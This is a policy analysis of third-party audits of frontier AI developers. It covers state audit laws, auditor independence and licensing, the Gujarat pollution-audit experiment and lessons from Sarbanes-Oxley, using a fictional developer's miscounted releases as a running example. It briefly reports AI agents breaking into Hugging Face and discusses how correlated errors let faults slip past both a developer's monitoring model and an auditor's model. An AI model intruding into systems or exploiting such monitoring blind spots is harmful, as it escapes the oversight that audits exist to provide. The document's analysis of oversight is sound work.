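Larkfield has until 31 March to publish the redacted report and send it to the state. It should correct its own figure at the same time. The good-faith defence may cover the original figure, since Larkfield overlooked the six previews, but it won't apply if Larkfield repeats that figure in April.

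The attorney general may then ask questions. The Act gives access only to the redacted report, so the office would have to use its general powers of investigation to get the deployment logs. California's difficulty in getting records from OpenAI suggests that this could take months.

Larkfield could be fined because it broke its own framework. The Act doesn't specify whether nine late reviews are one violation or nine. The maximum fine would be $1 million if a court treated them as one first violation, and $25 million if it treated them as nine ($1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the other eight). The actual fine would depend on severity, so it should be much smaller for a late review of a small update than for giving outsiders a model before the hacking tests were complete.

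Larkfield's customers can't sue under the Act, since it creates no private right of action. But they may be able to sue under other laws and use the published audit as evidence. The Illinois Act explicitly preserves developers' duties under other laws. Duball reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a nonprofit and a law firm brought a class action against OpenAI under California's computer-access law.

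Larkfield might pay a fine and still leave the preview route open. The Illinois auditor has to recommend improvements where she finds deviations, but the Act doesn't require the developer to adopt them. The accord goes further, because its signatories' boards are supposed to make sure problems get fixed.

### Candour and legal exposure

The law firm Cooley warns its clients that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. It advises developers to review the role of legal privilege before their first audit. This is normal legal advice, but if every developer follows it, auditors may see less. Managers may discuss problems by phone, lawyers may take over internal investigations, and testers may hesitate to write down objections.

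The auditor may also become less candid. Larkfield's lawyers would press her to call the preview route an "opportunity for improvement" rather than a material deviation. She can refuse, but the company decides whether to hire her again next year.

In other industries, people who report mistakes get some legal protection. American pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a programme run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. Under a 2005 law, American hospitals can send analyses of medical errors to recognised safety organisations, and people who sue the hospital generally can't obtain those analyses, though they can still obtain the patient's medical records.

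The hospital rule would suit AI developers well. Larkfield could write a frank memo about why nobody noticed the preview route, and a court couldn't use the memo against it. The deployment logs and the list of people who used the previews would remain available. A state could also reduce the fine for a problem that the developer reported and fixed before the auditor found it.

Broader protection would let developers hide evidence. If everything a developer gave its auditor became confidential in court, a company that had deliberately left the previews out of its count could hide the proof by giving it to the auditor. Protection should therefore cover only analyses written for the audit, and developers that lie to the auditor or conceal records should lose it. The protection also shouldn't reduce compensation for anyone the model harmed.

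Auditors may also want legal protection. An earlier draft of the federal bill included a liability shield for IVOs, according to the privacy association IAPP. Without a shield, few firms may want to assess a model that could cause a billion dollars of damage. But a shield also gives assessors less reason to be careful, so a cap on damages for honest mistakes would be better than full immunity.

### Whistleblowers

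Even a candid report can only cover what its writers know. If a tester ran a dangerous experiment on a private machine and deleted the results, the experiment would not appear in the company's log or the auditor's recount, but a colleague might know about it. Illinois forbids developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also let these employees report problems anonymously within the company, send them monthly updates, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

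Directors don't always act on such warnings. According to a New York Times report that Duball summarises, OpenAI's staff raised concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face attack, and the company ignored them. Employees therefore need to be able to take a warning to the state if their managers ignore it.

The protection has gaps. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer who told Larkfield's auditor about the previews ran the deployment system, so he might not qualify. The law also protects reports to state and federal officials and certain colleagues, but not to the outside auditor. Illinois's general whistleblower law may fill some of these gaps, but an engineer shouldn't have to consult a lawyer to learn whether he can safely answer an auditor's question.

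The Act also seems to contain a drafting mistake. It exempts whistleblowers' reports from freedom-of-information requests, but the exemption refers to reports made under section 30, while the whistleblower rules are in section 20. Illinois should correct this before an employee has to rely on the exemption.

A whistleblower may also be wrong or, like Larkfield's engineer, may have seen only part of what happened, so someone still has to check the tip against the server logs.

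## Who may audit and who checks the auditors

Larkfield's auditor found six releases that the company had left out, and its result fell from 95 per cent to 86. Larkfield must now decide whether to hire her again or switch to a firm that reads policies and interviews managers but never asks for deployment logs. Most audits have this conflict of interest, because the company under audit chooses the auditor, pays her and can replace her. An auditor who wants to keep the client can help it without lying, by settling a few close calls in its favour, such as whether six missing previews are material.

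### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Some of the best evidence on this conflict comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, in which some plants no longer chose or paid their auditors.

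The experiment covered 473 plants around the state's two largest cities. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
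- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of readings falsely showed compliance, many of them just below the legal limit. The new system cut these false readings by 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants that had not chosen them. This suggests that the reports changed because of the incentives rather than because the auditors were better.

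The plants also cut their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28 per cent according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations. The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. Honest reports seem to have changed conduct mainly where a bad report could lead to severe penalties.

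We can't tell how much each of the four changes contributed, because the researchers introduced them together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had its own effect, but that comparison was not randomised.

Several safeguards had already failed in Gujarat. The state certified its auditors, required degrees in engineering, chemistry and biology, and renewed each certificate every two years. No firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose the certificate. Yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 to carry out, so many auditors presumably skipped some measurements.

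Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015. The research funder 3ie reports that the new scheme also included a fixed fee and rechecks by academic auditors. It credits the reform partly to broad agreement, including among the factories and auditors, that the old system wasn't working.

### What carries over to a few large clients

The conflict of interest is worse in frontier AI because there are far fewer companies to audit. An audit firm with three frontier clients might lose a third of its income by offending one of them. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake.

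Random assignment would still help. If four firms were qualified and a public body drew one each year, Larkfield's auditor would have a one-in-four chance of being chosen again, regardless of what she wrote. But one firm may have designed Larkfield's controls, another may own its shares, and a third may lack anyone who understands biological risk. The public body would need to exclude such firms before the draw, which in some years might leave only one.

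A central pool is easier to set up with a few rich companies than with hundreds of factories. Six developers paying $1 million each would fund six moderately deep audits. The public body would have to base the fee on the work required, since too low a fee would encourage the shortcuts that auditors took in Gujarat.

A regulator would do better to recheck part of every audit than to choose whole audits at random. If it rechecked each of six audits a year with a probability of 20 per cent, there would be a 26 per cent chance (0.8^6) that it rechecked none of them that year. A second auditor could recount Larkfield's releases from the server logs and should also get 66. An opinion that a safeguard was adequate would be harder to recheck, because two competent people might disagree. For the same reason, accuracy bonuses work only for questions with a definite answer.

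Neither Illinois nor California has adopted central assignment or payment of auditors. A weaker remedy would be to appoint the auditor for a fixed term of perhaps five years. The developer could not end the term early and would have to pay each year's fee before the auditor reports. New York's attorney general reached a similar agreement on advance payment with credit rating agencies in 2008. The auditor would still hope for renewal, but she could deliver several unwelcome reports before the term ended.

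*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading this kind of independence from 0 to 3. A company that reviews itself gets 0, and a second team in the same reporting line gets 1. A separate organisation that the company pays gets 2. An auditor gets 3 only if someone other than the company appoints and pays her and she has an enforceable right of access. An Illinois auditor would get 2, while Gujarat's randomly assigned auditors come close to 3. The scale is useful because both would otherwise simply be called "independent".

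### The Illinois and California rules

The Illinois General Assembly passed an Act that bans financial interests between a developer and its auditor in either direction, as well as fees that depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. No agency approves the auditor before the audit starts. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a large consulting contract or a grant from the developer would disqualify a firm.

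California went further on who may audit, but it doesn't require any developer to be audited. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026, after both had changed considerably.

Under SB 813, expert auditors can become independent verification organisations (IVOs). *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the scheme as voluntary and gives a start date of 1 January. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for becoming an IVO and decide how it will suspend or remove IVOs. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), directs the agency to consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of AI systems, has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest, and is free of the assessed company's control. An IVO must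 also report every year on its methods and on any changes in funding that affect its independence.

An IVO may take a market-rate fee from the company it assesses, provided that neither the payment nor the amount depends on the result. An earlier draft, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), defined an IVO as having no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on that company. The final criteria leave out "financial". This is more accurate, because the client pays the IVO, but it removes the strictest safeguard in the draft.

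Earlier versions would also have given certified developers a legal advantage if someone sued them for harm. Under the final law, a court may treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive. This gives developers one less reason to hire an IVO, but it also removes what would have been a strong incentive to find the most lenient one.

AB 1405 covers a wider group of auditors and requires them to register. Under the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 1 January 2029 nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without joining a public registry. A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor who tests whether Larkfield follows the framework that California requires would probably need to register, even if Larkfield hired her voluntarily, but a laboratory that only measures a model's hacking ability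 might not.

An auditor registers without an examination, by giving the state her contact details, any certifications, the laws she audits under, a description of her services and her standard procedures. She must then follow recognised standards where they exist, use a team with the necessary skills, and list any gaps in her evidence or access in each report. The agency can remove her for breaking the rules, but only after giving her notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem.

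| | Illinois audit law, from 2028 | California registry law, from 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Financial ties | None in either direction | None that would reasonably be expected to impair independence |
| Fee that depends on the result | Banned | Not mentioned, but banned for IVOs under SB 813 |
| Auditing one's own work | Not mentioned | Banned |
| Auditing a former employer | Report must disclose conflicts | 12-month wait for anyone who had a material role in the matter under audit |
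| Taking a job with the developer | Not mentioned | No negotiations during the audit; allowed afterwards |
| Maximum years with one client | None | None |

An earlier version of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, but under the final text an auditor could join Larkfield the day after signing its audit. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods in both directions, along with standard contract terms that make it harder for a company to shop for a favourable auditor. California should restore the old rule, at least for lead auditors, because an auditor hoping for a job has much the same conflict of interest as one hoping for another contract.

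Licensed accountants must also register, but the law treats them as meeting its independence and reporting rules if they follow their own profession's standards. California's accountancy board, rather than the agency, investigates complaints about them.

Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to recommend how the state could license IVOs, and legislators could have a bill to consider in early 2027, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition campaigns for such laws. Illinois developers must start hiring auditors in January 2028, so the first audits may well begin before any state has a list of approved firms.

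### Who could do the work

| | Skill | Independence | Capacity | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting firms | Strong on records, sampling and controls; weaker on model tests | Detailed professional rules, but many also sell consulting | Large staffs worldwide | Long practice with confidential company records |
| Security assessors | Strong on access controls and intrusions; weaker on biological risk or deceptive models | Depend on repeat clients; some also hold accreditation | Established firms, though few frontier AI specialists | Used to examining live systems |
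| AI evaluation non-profits | Strong on model behaviour and dangerous abilities; less practised at auditing controls | No shareholders, but some rely on developers for funding or access | Small teams | Sometimes very deep, usually by the developer's consent |
| Government institutes | Strong on national security threats | No fee from the developer, but exposed to political pressure | Limited by public budgets and pay | Can draw on classified knowledge; often need the developer's consent |

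An accounting firm could have recounted Larkfield's releases with little help, but it would have struggled to judge whether 300 hacking tasks measure real offensive skill. METR is better at judging such tests than at checking records, and its team inside Anthropic has only six members. Government institutes avoid the fee problem, but a minister who wants to attract AI investment might prefer a mild report.

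Desai, whose security assessment firm Schellman sells AI audits, similarly distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand model behaviour and attacks, from assurance professionals, who know how to test governance and evidence, and says that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything. Desai also gives an example of a conflict of interest that the White House accord does not rule out, in which a firm helps design a developer's controls and then issues a favourable report on them. California's ban on auditing one's own work directly addresses this conflict.

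The obvious answer is a joint team, which Brundage and colleagues suggest forming through subcontracting or a consortium. An early example is a joint offering from the American accountants' institute and AIUC, a company that sets a standard for AI agents. It combines an accountant's examination of security controls with technical tests of the agents, repeated every quarter. Frontier developers would need a much deeper audit, but the same division of labour makes sense. The lead auditor should sign for the whole report, because otherwise each firm could assume that another had checked the deployment logs.

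Access also affects independence, since even a nonprofit funded by grants may hesitate to publish harsh findings if the developer can end its access. Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that evaluators should have no financial interest in the developer and should generally be free to publish their concerns, except for confidential information, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). A legal right of access would protect evaluators better than a revocable promise from the developer.

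### Auditors who use the developer's model

Auditors will probably use AI to read millions of log entries. If Larkfield's auditor used Larkfield's own model, she could miss what the company missed, despite being financially independent of it.

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate how much correlated mistakes reduce the value of the auditor's system. Suppose Larkfield's monitoring system and the auditor's system each miss 20 per cent of faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 4 per cent of faults will get past both. If the mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, the figure is 12 per cent. If the two systems always fail together, it is 20 per cent, so the auditor's system adds nothing. In general, when each system misses a share p of faults and the correlation is ρ, the share missed by both is p² + ρp(1 − p).

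Adding more copies of the same model helps surprisingly little. If the correlation between reviewers' opinions is ρ, n reviewers are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten reviewers are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them is equivalent to more than two. The 0.5 is an assumed value, and nobody has measured the correlation for a real compliance audit. With little effort, the auditor can use another company's model, disclose which one, and have a person repeat the checks her conclusion depends on, but people and models may still overlook the same difficult cases.

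### The dispute over licensing

Supporters of licensing fear that some auditors won't know what to look for and that others will prefer not to find problems. A reader of an audit report has trouble recognising either kind. Brundage and colleagues want a tiered accreditation programme with endorsements for specialities, so that a firm could qualify to audit information security without also qualifying to judge biological risk. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI or could audit it, so they too have an interest in how the market develops.

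Opponents fear that licensing would limit auditing to a few firms. The field is so young that a state might license people for skills that are out of date within two years. Large accounting firms could easily handle the paperwork, while a group of ten researchers who know how to catch a deceptive model might not. If only three firms had licences, developers would pay more and auditors would have less reason to improve. Technology trade groups made related objections in California. BSA, which represents software companies, welcomed the removal of a proposed state standards commission from SB 813 but still called a state framework for IVOs premature. Industry associations also opposed an earlier version of AB 1405, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405*.

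Trade groups represent companies that auditors would examine, so their concern for small audit firms deserves some scepticism, but their argument is reasonable. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that safety audits work best with a defined set of expectations. A licensing exam would have little to test without those expectations.

How strictly to control who may audit depends largely on how quickly someone would notice a bad audit. A city could let almost anyone open a restaurant because customers soon discover the bad ones. But catastrophes are rare, so a negligent auditor of catastrophic risks might go unnoticed for a decade, and then the discovery would come too late. That favours some control over who may audit. However, the Gujarat auditors misreported pollution readings despite having certificates and the right degrees. Their certificates may have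 shown only that they were able to measure pollution.

The best compromise for now is probably to let auditors register easily but inspect their work strictly. A state could register any auditor who discloses her methods, funding and staff. It could then recheck some of her early work and reserve the most sensitive audits for auditors who pass. California's registry keeps entry open, and its IVO designation could identify the experts, but neither of the laws behind them provides for routine checks of completed audits.

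### Accreditation under ISO/IEC 42006

National accreditation bodies already check some auditors. A developer that wants its AI management system certified under ISO/IEC 42001 hires a certification body. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for certification bodies, including rules on impartiality and auditor competence. The accreditation body reviews the certification body's files and watches its auditors at work. It can withdraw accreditation if the certification body does not meet the requirements.

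Accreditation gives readers a quick way to weed out worthless certificates. If an unaccredited firm certifies Larkfield, it's possible that nobody outside the firm has checked whether its auditors are competent. Accreditation bodies also have experience supervising private auditors across many industries, which a new AI agency would otherwise have to build from nothing.

But the developer still chooses and pays the certification body. Accreditation also covers only competence to audit a management system. It doesn't show that the auditors can tell whether a model could help with a biological weapon, or even that they would search the server logs for missing releases. Illinois could accept accreditation as some evidence of an auditor's competence, but should not treat it as sufficient.

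### Inspecting the auditors' work

California will rely mainly on complaints. Anyone will be able to report a registered auditor's misconduct through a state website, and the agency may then investigate and obtain the information it needs. Auditors must keep the documents behind their results for at least ten years and may not retaliate against employees who report misconduct. Those employees are the most important source of complaints, because a developer that received a lenient report has no reason to complain and the public usually can't tell that it was lenient.

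Routine inspection of auditors would find more problems. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American body that inspects accounting firms. The nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. They also want companies, charities, investors and insurers to pay for public studies of audit quality, which could begin without a new law. Peer review by other audit firms would be quicker to organise, but in a market of four firms, reviewers might hold back criticism of a firm that could review them the next year.

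An inspector could also test auditors by planting errors. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which whoever hires a monitor secretly changes something to see whether the monitor reports it. With a developer's help, an inspector could remove two releases from the list that the auditor receives, see whether she finds them, and restore them before anyone publishes the result. This would test the skill that mattered at Larkfield, but only if the developer doesn't warn the auditor.

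An inspector who checks an audit needs to see what the auditor saw. Illinois gives the auditor access but doesn't extend it to inspectors, and it doesn't require the auditor to keep her working papers. If she left them in a sealed file at the company, an inspector could use them only if the company agreed to open it. Illinois should give inspectors the same access as the auditor, under the same security rules, and require someone to keep the working papers.

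## Comparison with the audit of company accounts

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, already gives inspectors in the United States this kind of access to the audits of company accounts. The Act also requires companies to disclose serious weaknesses in their controls and to report when they have fixed them, so it is the closest existing model for auditing AI developers' progress on compliance.

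### How the parts fit together

Suppose a company reports sales of $10 million for December. Common accounting rules determine when a sale counts, so the company can't include an order it will deliver in January. Internal controls, such as matching each invoice to a delivery note, help prevent mistakes in the figure. The chief executive and chief financial officer sign a statement that the accounts are fair. An outside auditor tests the figures, for instance by asking customers what they owe. She answers to the board's audit committee, whose independent directors hire her, set her fee and can dismiss her. Inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) may later review her file to check whether she had enough evidence for her opinion.

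The PCAOB also sets auditing standards and can discipline auditors, as JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* explains. Public companies and brokers pay a fee that funds it, so it doesn't need money from the firms it inspects. But it depends on the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, which appoints its members and approves its budget.

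### Sections 302 and 404

Section 302 of the Act requires the two executives to sign a statement in every quarterly and annual report certifying that, as far as they know, the report contains no material falsehood or omission. They also accept responsibility for the company's controls and confirm that they have told the auditor and the audit committee about any serious weaknesses in those controls and any fraud by managers, however small. Section 906 requires a second certificate and makes it a crime to knowingly sign a false one. An executive who does so wilfully faces up to 20 years in prison.

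Section 404(a) requires the managers of every public company to assess once a year whether its controls over financial reporting work. Section 404(b) requires the outside auditor to give a separate opinion on those controls, though smaller companies are exempt. Weaver's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Filer Status and Registered Offerings* describes the auditor's opinion as one of the more resource-intensive yearly duties.

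Section 404 is about the accuracy of the report, so a company can lose money on every sale and still pass if it records the losses correctly. An equivalent for Larkfield, the fictional developer, would test how it counts its releases, not whether it was wise to launch them. Larkfield would have failed for 2026 because its method of counting left out six previews.

### From a material weakness to a proven repair

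A material weakness is a flaw in a company's controls that creates a reasonable possibility of a material error getting into the accounts without anyone catching it in time. The flaw counts even if no error has occurred. If a company has even one material weakness at the end of its financial year, its managers can't conclude that its controls are effective, and they must disclose the weakness. Companies usually also describe how they plan to fix it, and they must report important changes to their controls every quarter, so investors can follow a weakness from one public report to the next.

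Larkfield could report the flaw in its release count in the same way. In its corrected report for 2026, it would state that its controls over the count were not effective on 31 December. In March 2027, it would change the export to include previews and tell an engineer from another team to compare the list with the server logs every month. It couldn't yet call the weakness fixed, because a new control has to run long enough for someone to test it. Once managers had examined the comparisons for April, May and June and found that the engineer did them properly, they would declare the repair complete. The auditor would then test the repair herself.

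Under the PCAOB's standards, a company can ask its auditor between annual audits for an opinion on whether one named weakness still exists, provided managers first state in writing that they have fixed it and can show evidence. Companies rarely ask, but the procedure would suit AI developers well, since a customer may not want to wait for the next annual audit to learn whether a gap in the safeguards is closed.

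Developers should not copy the timing of section 404, under which managers and auditors judge the controls as they stand on the last day of the financial year. A company that had a weakness until September could still get a clean opinion in December. This makes some sense for accounts, because the company can correct an error from March before it publishes the annual figures. But Larkfield can't take back a preview that outsiders used in April, so its auditor should judge the whole year, as she did when she counted nine releases without a timely review.

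### Enron's missing signatures

Enron, an energy company in Texas, went bankrupt in December 2001. Two years earlier, its directors had let the chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, run private partnerships that traded with Enron, although he could profit at the company's expense. The directors knew this was risky, so they required other senior managers to approve each deal. Staff prepared an approval sheet for each one, and the directors reviewed the deals once a year.

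This control failed first. A committee of Enron's board investigated after the scandal and found that the signature of Jeffrey Skilling, the company's president and later chief executive, was missing from many of the sheets. The directors' yearly reviews were brief. In November 2001 Enron admitted that it should have included several of the entities it dealt with in its own accounts, and cut its reported profits for 1997 to 2000 by almost $600 million.

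The later safeguards failed too. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $52 million from the company in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. When one of Andersen's accounting experts, Carl Bass, objected to Enron's methods, the team auditing Enron overruled him, and Andersen later took him off Enron matters after Enron complained. No public body inspected audit firms at the time. The firms reviewed one another, and Deloitte gave Andersen a passing review a few weeks after Enron's bankruptcy.

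An auditor working under section 404 would probably have noticed the unsigned sheets, since checking a sample of approvals is routine. But she might not have found Fastow's secret promises that his partnerships wouldn't lose money, because the people who made them kept them out of the records. An auditor who finds 57 valid signatures at an AI company could likewise miss a private agreement between the reviewer and the engineers to ignore a bad test.

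### The PCAOB in 2026

The PCAOB came close to abolition in 2025, when the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have eliminated it, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members. CFO Dive reports that the SEC also cut the board's 2026 budget by 9.4 per cent to $362 million and the chair's pay by 52 per cent. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired auditor from Ernst & Young, one of the Big Four accounting firms. The board has changed after elections before, but the cuts make this change more consequential.

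In November the PCAOB approved a five-year plan and a smaller budget of $350 million for 2027, which the SEC still has to clear. Umesh (2026) reports in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* that the plan includes overhauling inspections to find poor audits faster. The board has also proposed dropping a rule that would require the largest audit firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*.

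Every year, inspectors visit the firms that audit more than 100 public companies. They visit smaller firms at least every three years. At each firm, they review parts of selected audits. The main measure is the share of those audits in which the auditor lacked enough evidence for their opinion. In 2025 inspectors looked at 780 audits by 143 firms, and the results were much better than a year earlier (Jha, 2026, *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*).

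| Auditors | Deficient audits, 2024 | Deficient audits, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Big Four firms in the US | 20% | 8% |
| US firms outside the global networks, inspected yearly | 52% | 18% |
| US firms outside the global networks, inspected less often | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US firms in the global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Non-US firms outside the global networks | 76% | 58% |
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |

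Brokerages, which the PCAOB covers in a separate programme, get worse audits. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that 66 per cent had faults in 2025, down from more than 75 per cent. More than 20 years after the Act, many auditors still sign opinions without doing enough work, even though they have detailed standards and expect inspections. The first AI auditors will have no such standards and won't expect inspections, so their early work could easily be worse.

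A deficient audit doesn't necessarily mean that the accounts were wrong, as the PCAOB (2026) notes in its inspection report on Deloitte, which had three deficient audits out of 64. Only one of 312 audits that inspectors reviewed led a company to restate its accounts, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026). The center, which represents the audit profession, adds that the inspected audits are not a representative sample. An auditor who never asked for Larkfield's deployment logs would have done a deficient audit even if the company's count had been right.

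### A fall that may be too good to be true

George Kramer, who spent 12 years in the PCAOB's legal office, doubts the Big Four's inspection results in *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). The rate for 2025 was 8 per cent. He calculates that it would have been 17 per cent if the trend since 2022 had continued, or 14 per cent if he leaves out 2022. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 28 to 5 per cent in one year, and he puts the odds of that happening by chance at about 1 in 6,000.

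The dates of the reports also make Kramer suspicious. A year earlier, all four reports had the same date. This time the reports on Deloitte and KPMG are dated 21 May, the one on PricewaterhouseCoopers 12 June, and the one on Ernst & Young 22 July. Firms see a draft, may ask the board to change it, and may then appeal to the SEC. He thinks some firms may have got findings removed, though he admits this is speculation. The new chair's former firm had one of the steepest falls, and neither the PCAOB nor the SEC has said whether he stayed out of its case.

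His argument gives good grounds for ruling out luck but weaker grounds for saying what did cause the fall. The calculation assumes that inspectors picked similar audits in both years, so a switch to easier ones could explain it. Some of the fall may also be a return to earlier levels. The Big Four's rate was 12 per cent in 2020, 16 per cent in 2021 and 26 per cent in 2022, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (2025). Or the firms may have improved. Logothetis said in October that the PCAOB was still working out what had produced the results.

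The public can't settle the question because the law keeps drafts and appeals confidential. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. To avoid this problem, it should publish how it selects audits, how many draft findings it drops, and the kinds of reasons for dropping them. It should also have a budget that a hostile administration can't cut in a single year.

The PCAOB's method for getting audit firms to improve is less controversial. The PCAOB keeps criticisms of a firm's quality controls private for 12 months and then publishes only those the firm hasn't addressed, which gives the firm a strong reason to act. Twelve months would be too long for dangerous models, but an inspector could use the same method with a shorter deadline for flaws that don't put anyone at immediate risk.

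### What section 404 costs and what it buys

The SEC proposed in May 2026 to exempt many more companies from the auditor's opinion on controls. Ho explains in *SEC Proposes Expanding Sarbanes-Oxley Auditor Attestation Exemptions, Other Reforms to Boost IPOs* that only companies whose publicly traded shares are worth at least $2 billion would still need one, up from $700 million for the current top category. Even these companies would need one only after reporting to the SEC for five years. In a letter opposing the plan, the law professor George Georgiev (2026) notes that about 1,600 companies, or 58 per cent of those now covered, would lose the requirement. One of them is GE Vernova, an energy equipment maker with about 75,000 employees, which separated from General Electric too recently to meet the five-year test.

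Accounting firms could lose more than $400 million in fees, according to *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* (Umesh, 2026). Spread over 1,600 companies, that is about $250,000 each, not counting the time of the companies' own staff. When the SEC exempted a group of smaller companies in 2020, it estimated that each would save about $210,000 a year, roughly half of it in audit fees.

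The benefits are harder to measure. The accounting researchers Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay studied small companies that were exempt from section 404(b) between 2007 and 2014, and estimated that the exemption saved them a total of $388 million in audit fees. But some of the companies had weaknesses that they neither disclosed nor fixed, which reduced their later earnings by an estimated $719 million. Share prices also took longer to reflect the problems. The earnings estimate depends on a statistical model of which companies had hidden weaknesses, so it is far from exact, but it suggests that the exemption cost investors more than it saved.

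Other research shows why managers' own assessments are not enough. Jean Bedard and Lynford Graham studied early audits under section 404 and found that auditors, not the companies, detected about three-quarters of the unfixed control problems. Companies also tended to rate problems as less serious than the auditors did. AI developers have similar reasons to assess themselves leniently.

Supporters of the SEC's plan argue that cheaper compliance would persuade more companies to go public. Georgiev calls the evidence for this mixed at best, since several studies attribute the decline in small listings mainly to other causes, such as the preferences of large investors. The argument has little force for frontier developers in any case, because a dangerous model is no safer when a small company owns it.

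### The White House accord beside the accounting system

All four layers of the White House accord have counterparts in accounting, but the accounting system has other parts that the accord lacks.

| Part of the accounting system | Counterpart in the accord | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Common rules on what to report | None; each company sets minimum standards for its own controls | Shared definitions |
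| Statement signed by top executives | None | A named person who faces penalties for a false report |
| Internal controls and managers' yearly assessment | Internal controls and a team that checks them | A duty to publish weaknesses and repairs |
| Outside audit | Outside auditor or evaluator | Auditing standards and a published opinion |
| Audit committee | Independent committee of the board | Explicit power to hire and dismiss the auditor |
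| Inspection by the PCAOB | None | Anyone who checks the auditor's work |

The signature would be the easiest to add. Executives signed the accord, but they were promising future action, whereas section 302 makes them vouch for results. If Larkfield's chief executive had risked prison over the figure of 57 out of 60, somebody would probably have asked how staff had compiled the list. Inspection would take much longer to arrange and would need a law, because the companies can't easily give an outside body power over their auditors. The accord leaves room for later federal legislation, according to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

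### Where the comparison breaks down

Accountants use money as a common unit, so they can add the value of a factory to a bank balance, subtract a debt and get a meaningful total. The results of a biology test and a security review have no common unit, so they can't be added together. Double-entry bookkeeping also records each transaction in two places, so some mistakes show up as totals that don't match. Larkfield gets a little of this benefit when it compares its release list with its server logs, but such a comparison can't show that a test measured the wrong thing.

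Outsiders can confirm many of the figures in company accounts. An auditor can ask a bank how much a company has on deposit, and the bank has no obvious reason to lie. If a developer claims that its model won't deceive its users, the auditor has no comparable outsider to ask. Even in accounting, outside confirmation works only if the auditor uses it properly. At Wirecard, a German payments company that collapsed in 2020, the auditors had for years accepted documents from a trustee as proof of large cash balances instead of asking the bank directly. About €1.9 billion of the company's reported cash probably never existed.

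Errors in company accounts and in compliance reports also do different kinds of damage. An accountant can ignore a $5,000 mistake in a company with profits of $1 billion, and if she misses a large one, the company can restate its accounts and compensate investors. Accounting failures can still do serious harm, as when people lost their pensions at Enron, but courts can measure the loss in money. A developer can't undo the release of a model that has already helped someone make a biological weapon. One such failure would outweigh thousands of correct entries, so a method designed to find errors in proportion to their size may lead auditors to check the wrong entries.

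These objections are strong against using an accounting-style audit to certify that a model is safe, but much weaker against using one to check whether a developer did what it promised.

### Standards came after disclosure

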